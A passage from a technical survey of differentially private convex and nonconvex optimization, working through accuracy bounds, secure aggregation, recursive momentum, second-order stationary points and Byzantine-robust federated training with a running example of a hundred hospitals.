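This bound can't be improved in general, because a one-parameter example attains it. The loss is −zθ + (λ/2)θ², where each record z lies between −1 and 1. The minimum is at the average of the records divided by λ, and changing one record from −1 to 1 moves it by exactly 2/(Nλ). With 50,000 records and λ = 0.001, it moves by 0.04.

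Chaudhuri and colleagues then add a noise vector b with a density proportional to

exp(−Nλε‖b‖/(2G)).

Two neighbouring datasets produce the same output only if their noise vectors differ by the distance between the two minima. That distance is at most 2G/(Nλ), so the densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε. A program can draw this noise by choosing a random direction and then a length from a gamma distribution with mean 2Gd/(Nλε). For a model with 122 parameters, G = 1 and ε = 0.5, the mean length is 9.8.

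Independent Laplace noise for each parameter is simpler to draw, but it must be scaled to a sensitivity up to √d times as large, or about 11 times for 122 parameters. The output-perturbation theorem of Jayaraman and colleagues specifies Laplace noise with scale 2G/(mnλε), although its proof uses Euclidean lengths. The theorem is correct if "Laplace" means the density used by Chaudhuri and colleagues. Independent Laplace noise of that scale would have a typical length of 1.2, and the worst-case ε would be 5.5 instead of 0.5. Multiplying the scale by 11 restores the guarantee but makes the noise about 40 per cent longer than the gamma method does.

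Chaudhuri and colleagues also proposed objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term b · θ/N to the objective before minimising it. This shifts the minimum least in directions where the loss curves most steeply, which is where a shift would increase the loss most. Objective perturbation was generally more accurate than output perturbation in their analysis and experiments. Its privacy proof matches each possible output with exactly one noise vector, and this requires a convex loss. Both methods need convexity for their privacy guarantees, unlike gradient perturbation.

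### The lowest excess risk

For gradient perturbation, the excess risk follows from a standard analysis of gradient descent. Let B be the distance from the starting point to the minimum, and let each of T steps have size η and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. The average of all the models along the way then satisfies

E[F] − min F ≤ B²/(2ηT) + (η/2)(G² + dσ²).

The term with B reflects the distance the search has to cover, and the other the errors of the individual steps. Small steps make the errors harmless but cover the distance slowly. With the best step size, the bound becomes B√((G² + dσ²)/T). Inserting the noise variance derived earlier, σ² = 8G²T ln(1/δ)/(N²ε²), gives

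E[F] − min F ≤ GB · √(1/T + 8d ln(1/δ)/(N²ε²)).

Taking more steps requires more noise at each step, but the search also averages over more steps, and the two effects cancel in the privacy term. With enough steps, the excess risk is therefore of order GB√(d ln(1/δ))/(εN).

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved this rate up to logarithmic factors for a version that uses one random record per step and takes N² steps. They also proved that every private method has an excess risk of at least order

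GB · min(1, √d/(εN))

on some convex loss and dataset, where B is now the size of the search region. The upper and lower bounds match apart from logarithms. If δ = 0, the optimal rate has d in place of √d, so allowing a small δ can reduce the error of a model with 122 parameters by a factor of about 11.

For μ-strongly convex losses, the upper bound falls to order G²d ln(1/δ)/(μN²ε²), again up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound matches it when μ is not too small relative to G/B. Doubling the number of records halves the rate for general convex losses and divides the strongly convex rate by four.

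### Why no private method can do better

The lower bound uses the loss −θ · z, where θ is a vector of length at most 1 and each record z has d entries, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d. The best θ points in the direction of the average record, so a method that always finds a good θ would reveal the averages of all d entries at once. Privacy limits how accurately anyone can publish that many averages.

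For δ = 0, a counting argument gives this limit. Choose 2^(d/2) possible records that are all well apart from one another, and for each of them imagine a dataset consisting of N copies. On each dataset, an accurate method must produce an answer close to the copied record with a probability of at least one half. Any two of the datasets differ in all N records, so differential privacy allows this probability to fall by a factor of at most e^(εN) when one dataset replaces another. Run on a single dataset, the method must therefore land near each of the 2^(d/2) records with a probability of at least ½e^(−εN). These outcomes exclude one another, so

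2^(d/2) · ½e^(−εN) ≤ 1.

With 122 parameters, ε = 0.5 and fewer than 84 records, every private method fails on at least one of the datasets.

For larger datasets, Bassily and colleagues add pairs of opposite records, which cancel in the average. The informative records then make up a smaller share of the data but are as hard to estimate as before, so the error falls only in proportion to 1/N. For δ > 0, a result by Mark Bun and colleagues replaces the counting argument and yields √d instead of d.

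The strongly convex bound uses the loss ½‖θ − z‖². The average loss is minimized at the average record, and the excess risk is half the squared estimation error, so an error of order √d/(εN) gives an excess risk of order d/(ε²N²). The losses used for the convex and strongly convex bounds are linear and quadratic, which are already smooth, so assuming more smoothness can't improve either rate. Real hospital data may still be much easier to learn from than these artificial datasets.

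### New patients

So far the excess risk has referred to the records at hand. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, studied the expected loss on new records from the same population. Apart from logarithms, the optimal excess risk is of order

GB · (1/√N + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εN)).

The term 1/√N is the error from having only a sample of the population, and it occurs even without privacy. It equals the privacy term when N = d ln(1/δ)/ε², or about 3,400 records for d = 122, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001. With 50,000 records, the sampling term is 0.0045 and the privacy term is 0.0012, so privacy adds relatively little to the hospitals' error.

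The proof depends on stability, meaning that replacing one record changes the final model only slightly. This holds because, on a smooth convex loss, a gradient step that isn't too long never moves two models further apart. The model therefore can't fit that record much better than it fits a new one. Earlier proofs gave a weaker error bound, of order N^(−1/4), when there are about as many parameters as records.

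*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives an algorithm that achieves the optimal rate in linear time, with no more gradient calculations than non-private training. For strongly convex losses, the optimal rate is of order 1/N + d ln(1/δ)/(ε²N²). According to *Faster Rates of Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2021), training can beat this rate if the loss is never negative and the best model's expected loss is close to zero.

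### A hundred hospitals as one data holder

If the hospitals add noise once, after averaging their gradients securely, each noisy gradient is the same as one computed by a single data holder with all mn records. The results above then apply with N = mn. For smooth, λ-strongly convex objectives, Jayaraman and colleagues proved that gradient perturbation has an expected excess risk of at most

C · G²βd ln²(mn) ln(1/δ)/(m²n²λ²ε²),

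where β is the smoothness, n is the size of the smallest hospital and C is an unspecified constant. For new patients, they add a term of order G²/(λN).

Their bound for output perturbation, in which the hospitals average complete local models, is

C · (G²(λ + β)/(n²λ²)) · (m² + d² ln²(d/δ)/(m²ε²) + d ln(d/δ)/ε).

Here δ is the probability that the bound fails. The bracket is roughly the square of m + d ln(d/δ)/(mε). The first term accounts for the distance between the average of the local minima and the joint minimum, and the second for the length of the noise. The sum is squared because a smooth loss rises at most in proportion to the squared distance from its minimum.

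The m² term does not contain ε, so weakening privacy cannot reduce it. If the total number of records is fixed, dividing them among ten times as many parties makes each party's n ten times smaller and the term 10,000 times larger. Gradient perturbation avoids this term because all parties compute their gradients at the same θ, and the average of those gradients is the gradient of the joint loss.

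However, the m² term can't be correct for hospitals with very different patients. Suppose two equally large hospitals fit a single parameter θ with the squared loss ½(xθ − y)² and a negligible penalty. Every record at one hospital has x = 0.6 and y = 0.6, so its best θ is 1. Every record at the other has x = 0.3 and y = 0, so its best θ is 0. The average of the two models is 0.5, but the best joint model is 0.8. This gap of 0.3 stays the same however many patients each hospital has, while the m² term shrinks in proportion to 1/n². The term is based on the distance bound of Pathak and colleagues, (m − 1)/(nλ), and the same objection applies to that bound.

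The strong-convexity argument at the start of this section provides a safe replacement. Let h be the average length of the hospitals' gradients at the joint minimum. The average of their local minima is then at most h/λ from the joint minimum. If the hospitals draw their patients from the same population, h is small and shrinks as each hospital gets more patients, but it stays large if their populations differ.

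In an experiment, Lowy and Razaviyayn divided a dataset on obesity among seven parties so that each held data on people at only one obesity level. A method that averaged noisy gradients outperformed one that averaged locally trained models by 10 to 30 per cent at every privacy level tested.

### What secure aggregation adds to accuracy

Lowy and Razaviyayn also found the optimal rates for hospitals that trust no aggregator and protect every message they send. The table gives the privacy term for each arrangement, omitting constants and most logarithms. The last column gives the value of the general convex term for 100 hospitals with 500 records each, when d = 122, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.001 and G = B = 1.

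| Who adds the noise | Convex loss | Strongly convex loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospitals together, once, inside a secure sum | √(d ln(1/δ))/(εmn) | d ln(1/δ)/(ε²m²n²) | 0.0012 |
| Each hospital, in full | √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn√m) | d ln(1/δ)/(ε²mn²) | 0.012 |
| Each patient, in full | √(d ln(1/δ))/(ε√(mn)) | d ln(1/δ)/(ε²mn) | 0.26 |

Secure aggregation thus removes a factor of √m from the convex rate, the same as the saving in noise calculated earlier, and a factor of m from the strongly convex rate. Lowy and Razaviyayn remove the factor of √m with a shuffler, which hides who sent each message, but a secure sum has the same effect because it reveals only a gradient with central noise. Part of the saving is lost if the noise shares allow for collusion. If only 34 of the 100 hospitals need to be honest, the convex term grows by a factor of 1.7, as the noise does, and the strongly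 convex term by a factor of 2.9.

Without secure aggregation, no algorithm of the usual kind can avoid losing a factor of √m. Lowy and Razaviyayn prove this by considering what would happen if the hospitals' data were shuffled in every round. If all hospitals sample the same population, shuffling leaves the expected accuracy unchanged but strengthens the privacy of the whole procedure from ε to about ε/√m. The central lower bound applies to the shuffled procedure, and replacing ε with ε/√m in that bound gives the extra factor of √m. The proof covers nearly all known private algorithms, but not every possible one.

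These rates assume that all hospitals sample the same population. When the populations differ, Lowy and Razaviyayn's bound for smooth, strongly convex losses contains an extra factor of √(β/λ), which is about 16 when β = 1/4 and λ = 0.001. They did not determine whether this factor is necessary. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (2024) continues this work with error-optimal algorithms for parties whose data differ.

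### When only some parties take part

The optimal rates also assumed that every party takes part in every round. If only q of the m parties take part, the excess risk of the earlier methods grows by a factor of √(m/q), according to Reshef and Levy (2025) in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Convex Optimization*. For example, the excess risk would double if 25 of 100 hospitals took part in each round.

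Reshef and Levy removed this factor for smooth convex losses. In each round, a random group of parties takes part, and every member computes two gradients on one new record. With an untrusted server, the parties use noise that partly cancels between rounds instead of drawing it independently each time, and each party adjusts its noise to the number of rounds in which it participates. If training uses N records in total, the excess risk is of order

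1/√N + √(md)/(εN),

which matches the lower bound of Lowy and Razaviyayn. With a trusted server, √d replaces √(md). The computing time grows only in proportion to N, compared with N^(3/2) for Lowy and Razaviyayn's method and N^(9/8) for its 2024 successor. The method is best suited to large groups of phones, which are seldom all available at once. Hospitals can usually arrange to be online together.

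### The bounds and the 2018 experiment

Jayaraman and colleagues' classification experiment used the values of N, d, λ, ε and δ in the examples above, so its results can be compared with these theorems. Logistic loss has smoothness at most 1/4 when no record is longer than 1. With the unknown constant C set to 1, their bound for gradient perturbation is about 39, whereas the measured gap was on the order of 0.001 and an untrained model has a loss of only 0.69. For output perturbation with 100 parties, the bound is about 14,000.

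The 39 is the product of 0.0013, 117 and 250. The 0.0013 is the optimal strongly convex rate without extra logarithms, G²d ln(1/δ)/(λN²ε²). It is close to the measured gap, but this may be a coincidence because the constants are unknown. The 117 is the factor ln²(mn). The 250 is β/λ, which appears because gradient descent with a fixed step size needs about β/λ steps to get most of the way to the minimum, and every extra step requires more noise. The 2014 method of Bassily and colleagues avoids the β/λ factor by shortening its steps over time.

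The general convex bound derived above gives a better guarantee here because its constant is known. At the minimum, the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² can't exceed the starting loss of 0.69, so the minimum is within 37 of θ = 0. With B = 37, the bound approaches 0.12 as the number of steps increases, and is about 0.17 after 100,000 steps. The bound guarantees that the model learns something, but it is still roughly a hundred times the measured gap. The 2019 bound for new records has an explicit constant of 10 and gives about 1.7 here, again more than an untrained model's loss.

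Such bounds are useful mainly for showing how the error scales. Under Jayaraman and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of records reduces the error to about a quarter, and halving ε quadruples it. Comparing two methods by their upper bounds is riskier, because one bound may be looser than the other. The rows of the table above can be compared more reliably because each rate has a matching lower bound.

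To find out how good a particular model is, the hospitals have to measure it. Strong convexity provides a convenient way to do this, since it implies

F(θ) − min F ≤ ‖∇F(θ)‖²/(2λ).

With λ = 0.001, a gradient of length 0.002 at the final model would prove that the model's loss is within 0.002 of the minimum, even if nobody knows the minimum. The hospitals can compute the length of their joint gradient securely and publish it with noise. Replacing one record changes this length by at most 2G/N = 0.00004, so a separate release at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.001 needs noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0003.

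## What is proved when the loss is not convex?

The hospitals may prefer a neural network, whose loss is generally not convex, to logistic regression. Noisy gradient descent still has the same privacy guarantee, because clipping limits the effect of one record whatever the shape of the loss.

Output perturbation has no such guarantee. Suppose each record has the loss (θ² − 1)² − zθ, where z is 1 or −1, and records with z = 1 outnumber the others by one. The average loss has two minima, near θ = 1 and θ = −1, and the one near 1 is slightly lower. Changing one record from z = 1 to z = −1 makes the one near −1 lower, so the lowest point moves by about 2. Noise added to the trained parameter would have to hide that distance even with a billion records, but the gradient at any given θ changes by only 2/N, where N is the number of records.

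### An accuracy guarantee for several parties

The accuracy theorems that Jayaraman and colleagues published in 2018 cover only convex losses, but a nonconvex guarantee for several parties followed a year later. Wang, Jayaraman and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization*, let the parties combine their gradients and add noise inside a secure computation. They proved that the final model's expected gradient length is at most of order

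√G · (βKd ln(1/δ))^(1/4) / √(Nε),

where β is the smoothness and K is the loss at the start minus the lowest possible loss. A single data holder with all N records gets the same bound.

A simpler method, gradient descent that uses all the records at every step, shows where this rate comes from. Di Wang, Minwei Ye and Jinhui Xu analysed it for a single data holder in 2017. With step size 1/β and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each entry, smoothness implies

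E[F(θₜ₊₁)] ≤ F(θₜ) − ‖∇F(θₜ)‖²/(2β) + dσ²/(2β).

A long gradient therefore lowers the loss, and the noise undoes part of the progress. Since the loss can fall by at most K in total, adding up T steps gives

average of E‖∇F(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2βK/T + dσ².

Privacy requires σ² = 8G²T ln(1/δ)/(N²ε²), so as the number of steps T increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. In the convex case, extra steps did no harm. The best choice here is T = (Nε/2G) · √(βK/(d ln(1/δ))). A model chosen at random from the T models then has an expected gradient length of at most √8 times the expression above.

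The hospitals get this guarantee too if they use a secure sum. For 50,000 records, 122 parameters, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.001, G = 1, β = 1/4 and K = 0.69, the best number of steps is about 180 and the bound is 0.06. By comparison, a single record's gradient can have a length of 1. Halving the bound takes four times as many records.

### Recursive momentum

The simple method computes N gradients at each step, which becomes expensive for large datasets. Wang and colleagues reduced this cost with a technique called recursive momentum, which Ashok Cutkosky and Francesco Orabona had developed for training without privacy. Their algorithm works as follows:

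1. Each hospital computes gradients on a random batch of its own records. The secure computation averages them, adds Gaussian noise and reveals the result, v₀.
2. Everyone updates the model to θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜvₜ. The step size ηₜ is the smaller of ζ/(β‖vₜ‖) and 1/(2β), where ζ is the target gradient length.
3. On a new batch, the hospitals compute gradients at both the new and the old model. If the batch averages are a and a′, the secure computation reveals vₜ₊₁ = γa + (1 − γ)(vₜ + a − a′) + noise. The hospitals then return to step 2.
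4. After T steps, the output is one of the models, chosen at random, because the theorem bounds the average gradient length over all of them.

The expression vₜ + a − a′ corrects the previous estimate for the last move, so it keeps information from earlier batches, which averages out sampling errors. The small weight γ on the fresh gradient makes old errors fade.

The step-size rule also reduces the noise. No step is longer than ζ/β, so a record's gradient changes by at most ζ from one model to the next. Replacing one record in a batch of b records therefore moves vₜ₊₁ by at most 2((1 − γ)ζ + γG)/b, compared with 2G/b for an ordinary gradient. In their experiments on logistic regression, Wang and colleagues clipped gradients at 1 and changes in gradients at 0.01, and set γ = 0.01. With these values the sensitivity is about 50 times smaller. (The section on experiments swaps the two thresholds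 in the formula, which would remove nearly all of this gain, but the derivation supports the smaller value.)

According to the privacy theorem, the noise needs a variance of

σ² = 14T((1 − γ)ζ + γG)²α/(cN²ε), with α = 1 + ln(1/δ)/((1 − c)ε),

where c is any number between 0 and 1. The summary of the algorithm in the same paper has ε² in place of ε in the denominator. The theorem's version is the one that follows from the proof. A programmer who copied the summary would add twice the necessary variance at ε = 0.5, but only a seventh of it at ε = 7.

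### Does separate sampling weaken the guarantee?

The variance formula relies on random batches, because a record that is rarely used needs less noise to hide it. The lemma behind the formula assumes a single batch drawn from all N records, and the proof for several parties only replaces N with mn, but in the algorithm each hospital samples its own records.

Replacing a record at one hospital affects only that hospital's batch, so the privacy guarantee for its patients depends on the fraction of its own records that the hospital samples. If all hospitals sample the same fraction, the lemma applies to each of them and the formula still holds. If one hospital samples 10 per cent of its records while the formula assumes 2 per cent, the privacy parameter for its patients is 25 times as large as the formula gives.

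The lemma's second condition is harder to satisfy. Rényi differential privacy limits the privacy loss separately for each value of a number α, called the order, and the condition restricts which orders the lemma covers. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the conversion to (ε, δ) needs α to be at least 24. The smallest batch that Wang and colleagues tried on their census data had 50 of 32,561 records, and for batches of that size the lemma covers α only up to about 12, however much noise the parties add. The lemma therefore does not prove that the noise was sufficient, although a more precise calculation may well show that it was.

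The hospitals can avoid both problems by using all their records at every step. They keep the accuracy bound, as the derivation for the simple method shows, but lose the saving in computation.

### Tests with up to 16 parties

Wang and colleagues tested logistic regression with a nonconvex penalty, 0.001 · Σ θⱼ²/(1 + θⱼ²), on two public datasets. The a9a dataset has 32,561 training records with 123 features, and ijcnn1 has 49,990 records with 22. The table gives averages over ten runs at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

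| Method | Test loss, a9a | Gradient length, a9a | Test loss, ijcnn1 | Gradient length, ijcnn1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.335 | not reported | 0.210 | not reported |
| All records at every step, one data holder | 0.386 | 0.086 | 0.272 | 0.017 |
| Recursive momentum, one data holder | 0.352 | 0.050 | 0.234 | 0.008 |
| Recursive momentum, ten parties | 0.357 | 0.069 | 0.239 | 0.010 |

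The paper labels the loss columns "test error", but they are probably average losses. In the census behind the a9a data, about 24 per cent of people earn more than $50,000, so always predicting the lower income would give an error rate of only 0.24.

Dividing the data among ten parties made little difference to the loss. The gradient lengths are about the size that theory predicts. If no record is longer than 1, the simple method's bound on the gradient length for a9a is about 0.09 with the best number of steps. The convex bounds in the previous section were far less realistic, but they guaranteed a low loss, while this one guarantees only a short gradient.

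On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a four-layer network trained with recursive momentum misclassified 4.5 per cent of test images at ε = 1.2 and 2.9 per cent at ε = 7. With ordinary noisy stochastic gradient descent, the error rates were 5.3 and 2.9 per cent, and without privacy the error rate was 1 per cent. Results with 2 to 16 parties were similar to those with one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a five-layer network misclassified 47 per cent of images at ε = 10 and 39.5 per cent without privacy.

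The secure computation was slow because it drew the noise jointly inside garbled circuits. With five parties, one step took 18 seconds for the 123-parameter a9a model. For the MNIST network, with about 26,000 parameters, a step took about 40 minutes and transferred 337 gigabytes. The accuracy theorem depends only on the total noise, so noise shares would give nearly the same guarantee much faster.

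### How short can the gradient become?

Later work improved the accuracy guarantee. Let x = √d/(εN). A model with d = 10,000 parameters trained on N = 1,000,000 records at ε = 1 has x = 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2017 and 2019 bounds are of order x^(1/2), or 0.01 for this model.

In *Faster Rates of Convergence to Stationary Points in Differentially Private Optimization* (2022), Arora, Bassily and colleagues reduced this to x^(2/3), or 0.0022. Tran and Cutkosky reached the same rate the same year. Each phase of Arora and colleagues' algorithm starts with a noisy gradient from a large batch, and every later step adds a noisy estimate of how much the gradient has changed. Reusing earlier gradients in this way to reduce sampling error is called variance reduction.

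The gain in privacy comes from scaling the noise to the distance the model has just moved. If β = 1/4 and a step has length 0.01, one record's gradient changes by at most 0.0025, so hiding the change takes 400 times less noise than hiding a gradient of length 1. Errors accumulate as the changes are added up, so each phase begins with a fresh gradient.

Recursive momentum uses the same effect, and Arora and colleagues report that it can achieve a comparable rate. The last inequalities in the proof by Wang and colleagues also appear to give x^(2/3) with a smaller ζ than they chose.

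*How to Make the Gradients Small Privately* (Lowy, Ullman and Wright, 2024) improved the rate further with a warm start. The bound of Arora and colleagues is proportional to K^(1/3), so training gets closer to a stationary point if it starts from a model with a low loss. Lowy and colleagues therefore use half of the privacy budget to find such a model and the other half to run the phased algorithm.

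To find the starting model, they use the exponential mechanism, which needs no convexity. It covers a search region of diameter R with a fine grid and picks a grid point w with a probability proportional to exp(−εN·F(w)/(4GR)), so points with a low loss are more likely. The chosen point's loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order GR·d/(εN), apart from a logarithm. Since d/(εN) = x√d, inserting this for K gives

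(x² · x√d)^(1/3) = x·d^(1/6).

In the example, this is 0.00046. The new rate is better than x^(2/3) whenever d is less than εN.

However, the grid can contain up to (2RεN/d)^d points for a region of diameter R. With R = 1, this is 200^10,000, far too many to search. Including the logarithm and the factor of 20, the theorem bounds the starting model's excess loss by about 1.8GR, but every point in the region has excess loss of at most GR. The warm start therefore guarantees nothing at these sizes, and its advantage appears only with many more records.

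Arora and colleagues also proved that no private method can do better than order x on every loss and dataset, even if the loss is convex. As with the excess risk, this is because a model with a very short gradient under the loss ½‖θ − z‖² would reveal the average record too accurately. Their proof uses a related loss that is quadratic near its minimum and linear further away, which keeps the gradients bounded.

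| Result | Gradient length | In the example | Gradient calculations in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records at every step | x^(1/2) | 0.01 | 10 billion |
| Recursive momentum | x^(1/2) | 0.01 | 1 million, if the sampling lemma applies |
| Arora and colleagues | x^(2/3) | 0.0022 | 460 million |
| Warm start by the exponential mechanism | x·d^(1/6) | 0.00046 | infeasible |
| Lower bound for every private method | x | 0.0001 | none |

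For convex losses, the lower bound can be attained up to logarithmic factors. In August 2024, Lowy and colleagues described the gap for nonconvex losses as open and said they believed better algorithms could close it. They also ran a small simulation in which a practical warm start with noisy stochastic gradient descent helped for ε up to 1 but not for ε = 2 or 4. The simulation used only 100 records and 100 parameters, so it is little evidence about the theorem, which guarantees an improvement only when d is less than εN.

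For new patients from the same population, the guarantees are weaker. Arora and colleagues proved a rate of N^(−1/3) + x^(1/2), or 0.02 in the example, with an algorithm that uses each record only once. The lower bound is N^(−1/2) + x, or 0.0011. They note that the stability argument from the convex case does not work for the length of the gradient.

### Ruling out saddle points and hilltops

The gradient is small near both minima and maxima of the loss, so curvature is needed to tell them apart. A model is an α-second-order stationary point if its gradient is no longer than α and the loss curves downwards by at most √(Hα) in any direction, where H limits how fast the curvature changes. Even a poor local minimum meets both conditions. For the double well (θ² − 1)², H is 24 between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.01, the gradient has size 0.04, so the point meets the gradient condition for α = 0.04, but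 it fails the curvature condition because the curvature is about −4, below the permitted −0.98.

Daogao Liu and colleagues proved in 2023 that private training can find second-order points of the loss on the training records at the rate x^(2/3), the same rate as for points where only the gradient is known to be small. They also gave a rate of N^(−1/3) + x^(3/7) for the loss on new records. Tao, Cheng and colleagues found an error in this second result, which they describe in *Second-Order Convergence in Private Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization* (2025). The proof treats the gradients as exact, but training can only estimate them from samples. Estimated gradients require smaller steps, so training needs more steps and has fewer records for each one.

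Tao and colleagues proved a corrected rate of N^(−1/3) + x^(2/5) for a new algorithm. They changed the algorithm because repairing only the proof would have weakened the curvature guarantee. In the earlier example, the privacy term rises from 0.019 to 0.025. Lowy and colleagues' 2024 result for new records relies on the algorithm by Liu and colleagues, so it probably needs correcting too.

Earlier methods added extra noise to push the model away from saddle points, but Tao and colleagues use the noise already added for privacy. When the gradient becomes small, their algorithm takes a limited number of further steps and measures how far the model moves. At a saddle point, each such attempt moves the model beyond a set distance with a probability of at least one eighth, so the chance that 35 attempts all fail to do so is below 1 per cent. The test causes no additional privacy loss because it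 uses only models that training has already revealed.

A better rate of N^(−1/3) + x^(1/2) is also available. *Finding Differentially Private Second Order Stationary Points in Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a 2024 paper by Liu and Talwar, and proves the same rate for minimax problems, in which training minimises the worst loss that an opponent can cause. One application is adversarial training, where the opponent makes small changes to the inputs to mislead the model. The minimax theorem assumes that the opponent's problem is strongly concave, so that it has a single best answer.

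Tao and colleagues suspect that the lower bound for nonconvex losses is too low, because its proof uses only convex losses and short gradients. Lowy and colleagues had guessed, also without proof, that algorithms can reach the bound.

### Nonconvex losses with convex rates

Some nonconvex losses have no bad stationary points. A loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition if, for some μ > 0 and every θ,

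F(θ) − min F ≤ ‖∇F(θ)‖²/(2μ).

Strongly convex losses satisfy this inequality, and so do some nonconvex ones. For example, θ² + 3 sin²θ curves downwards in places, but its slope is zero only at its minimum. The double well does not satisfy the inequality because its slope is also zero at the top of the hill between its two minima.

Under this condition, a small gradient implies that the loss is nearly minimal. Michael Menart and colleagues (2023) found a private method with an excess risk of order d ln(1/δ)/(ε²N²), the same as for strongly convex losses apart from a factor that depends on β/μ. Lowy and colleagues used that method as a warm start and reduced the gradient norm to the lower bound x, up to logarithmic factors. With some limits on the constants, their result also covers the more general Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which allows other powers of the gradient norm.

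They reached the lower bound for quasar-convex losses as well. For these losses, there is a minimum θ* and a number q between 0 and 1 such that

F(θ) − min F ≤ (1/q) · ∇F(θ) · (θ − θ*).

A small step against the gradient therefore always brings the model closer to θ*, unless the model is already at a minimum. The standard analysis of gradient descent uses convexity only for this inequality with q = 1, so noisy gradient descent has the same excess risk bound as in the convex case, multiplied by 1/q.

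Neural networks with many more parameters than records often satisfy a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, at least in part of the parameter space. The hospitals could use this condition to check a trained model, as they can with logistic regression, but they would need to know μ, which they can no longer get from the penalty.

For generalised linear models, the loss depends on the parameters only through a weighted sum of the features. Some methods for regression with outliers use nonconvex losses of this kind. For such models, Arora and colleagues proved a rate of N^(−1/2) + (εN)^(−2/5), which does not depend on the number of parameters. With a million records and ε = 1, the rate is about 0.005, even for a model with a billion parameters.

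### Training without a trusted server

If the hospitals trust neither a server nor a secure sum, each has to add the full amount of noise to its own messages. Lowy, Ghafelebashi and Razaviyayn had proved guarantees of short gradients for this arrangement, and Tao and colleagues proved the first second-order guarantee for parties with different populations. For new records, their rate is

(mn)^(−1/3) + (√d/(√m·nε))^(2/5).

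The paper's introduction has mn in the second denominator, but the theorem has √m·n. With mn, adding noise locally would be as accurate as adding it once inside a secure sum. For 100 hospitals with 500 records each, 122 parameters and ε = 0.5, the privacy term is 0.11 with √m·n and 0.05 with mn.

Secure aggregation reduces x by a factor of √m, which is 10 for 100 hospitals. The convex privacy term shrinks by the same factor, but a nonconvex bound of order x^(1/2) shrinks only by a factor of 3.2, and one of order x^(2/3) by 4.6.

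Tao and colleagues also examined the alternative of training first and then privately searching all the models for a second-order point. Each party would have to share about d² noisy curvatures for a model with d parameters. The search avoids worsening the result only if d is at most of order (√m·nε)^(6/13), which is about 37 in the hospital example.

### Malicious parties

A party that sends false gradients can stop training from converging. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, assume a trusted server and up to f malicious parties among m, where f is less than half of m. They protect each honest party's entire dataset. Let H measure how much the honest parties' gradients differ from one another. On some problems, any method that satisfies these requirements leaves an expected squared gradient length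 of at least order

(f/m)H² + (1 + f/m) · dH² ln(1/δ)/(ε²(m − f)²).

Neither longer training nor weaker privacy reduces the first term, because a malicious party can pose as an honest one with unusual patients, and the server cannot tell which gradients to ignore. If a quarter of the parties are malicious, this term corresponds to a gradient length of about H/2. The number of records per party does not appear, because in the worst case each party holds many copies of a single record.

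The algorithm replaces the average with a trimmed mean. For each parameter, the server discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. Before trimming, the server mixes each party's message with the previous noisy result. This limits how far one party can move the new result and so reduces the noise.

The algorithm nearly matches the lower bound for strongly convex losses. For nonconvex losses, the privacy term in the gradient norm is of order (√d/(εm))^(1/2), while the lower bound has exponent 1. The 2017 rate for a single data holder also has exponent 1/2, but it counts records where this one counts parties.

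In tests on two image datasets with 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, the trimmed mean was the most accurate of the private methods under attack. But the server has to see every client's message to sort the values, so a secure sum is not enough. Hospitals that want to hide their gradients from the server would need a more general secure computation, which Xiang and colleagues consider too resource-intensive to be practical.

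### Can compression replace noise?

*Compressed Distributed Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with Differential Privacy* (Xie, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies parties that exchange compressed messages with their neighbours in a network. After T steps, the average squared gradient length is of order 1/√(mT), plus a term of order m/T. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with a known constant, the excess risk falls in proportion to 1/(mT). The paper also proves (0, δ)-differential privacy without added noise or any loss of accuracy in the limit.

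Random rounding shows how compression can protect data. A party might round 0.30 to 1 with probability 0.30 and otherwise to 0, and round 0.31 to 1 with probability 0.31. It is then hard to tell from the output which value was rounded, because the probability of each output differs by only 0.01 between the two. The rounding therefore satisfies (0, 0.01)-privacy for these two values.

With ε = 0, however, no value of δ gives both useful learning and good protection. Suppose a hospital uses 500 records in training. Replacing all of them, one after another, changes the probability of any set of messages by at most 500δ. At δ = 10⁻⁶ this is 0.0005, so the probabilities of the hospital's messages would be nearly the same whoever its patients were, and the joint model could learn almost nothing from its records. For the messages to depend strongly on the data, δ must be close to 1/500 = 0.002 or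 larger.

But a hospital that published one of its 500 records at random would satisfy (0, 0.002)-privacy, because each record has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being chosen. A δ large enough for accurate learning therefore also allows a patient's full record to be published. A positive ε avoids this problem, because the small effects of 500 records can then multiply to a factor of e^(500ε) while δ stays negligible.

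## Why are the nonconvex guarantees weaker?

The double well (θ² − 1)² shows most of the problems that arise without convexity. Some obstacles are impossibility results that hold for every method, some make particular techniques fail, and some are gaps between the best known method and the best known lower bound.

### Short gradients and high losses

A small gradient does not in general guarantee a low loss. The gradient of the double well, for example, is zero at its minima, where the loss is 0, but also at θ = 0, where the loss is 1. This follows from the shape of the loss, so more records or weaker privacy do not change it.

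The hilltop causes little trouble for noisy training. Near θ = 0, a gradient step of size 0.05 multiplies the distance from the top by about 1.2, so if the privacy noise moves the model by 0.001, the model is halfway to one of the minima about 35 steps later. A poor local minimum is harder to escape, because gradient steps lead back to it from every side.

With one parameter, the hospitals could train once from each side and keep the better model. With a separate double well for each of 122 parameters, there are 2¹²², or about 5 × 10³⁶, minima. If the loss is just the sum of these wells, training can still treat each parameter separately, but this stops working once another term links the parameters. For example, take a list of whole numbers a₁, …, a_d and the loss

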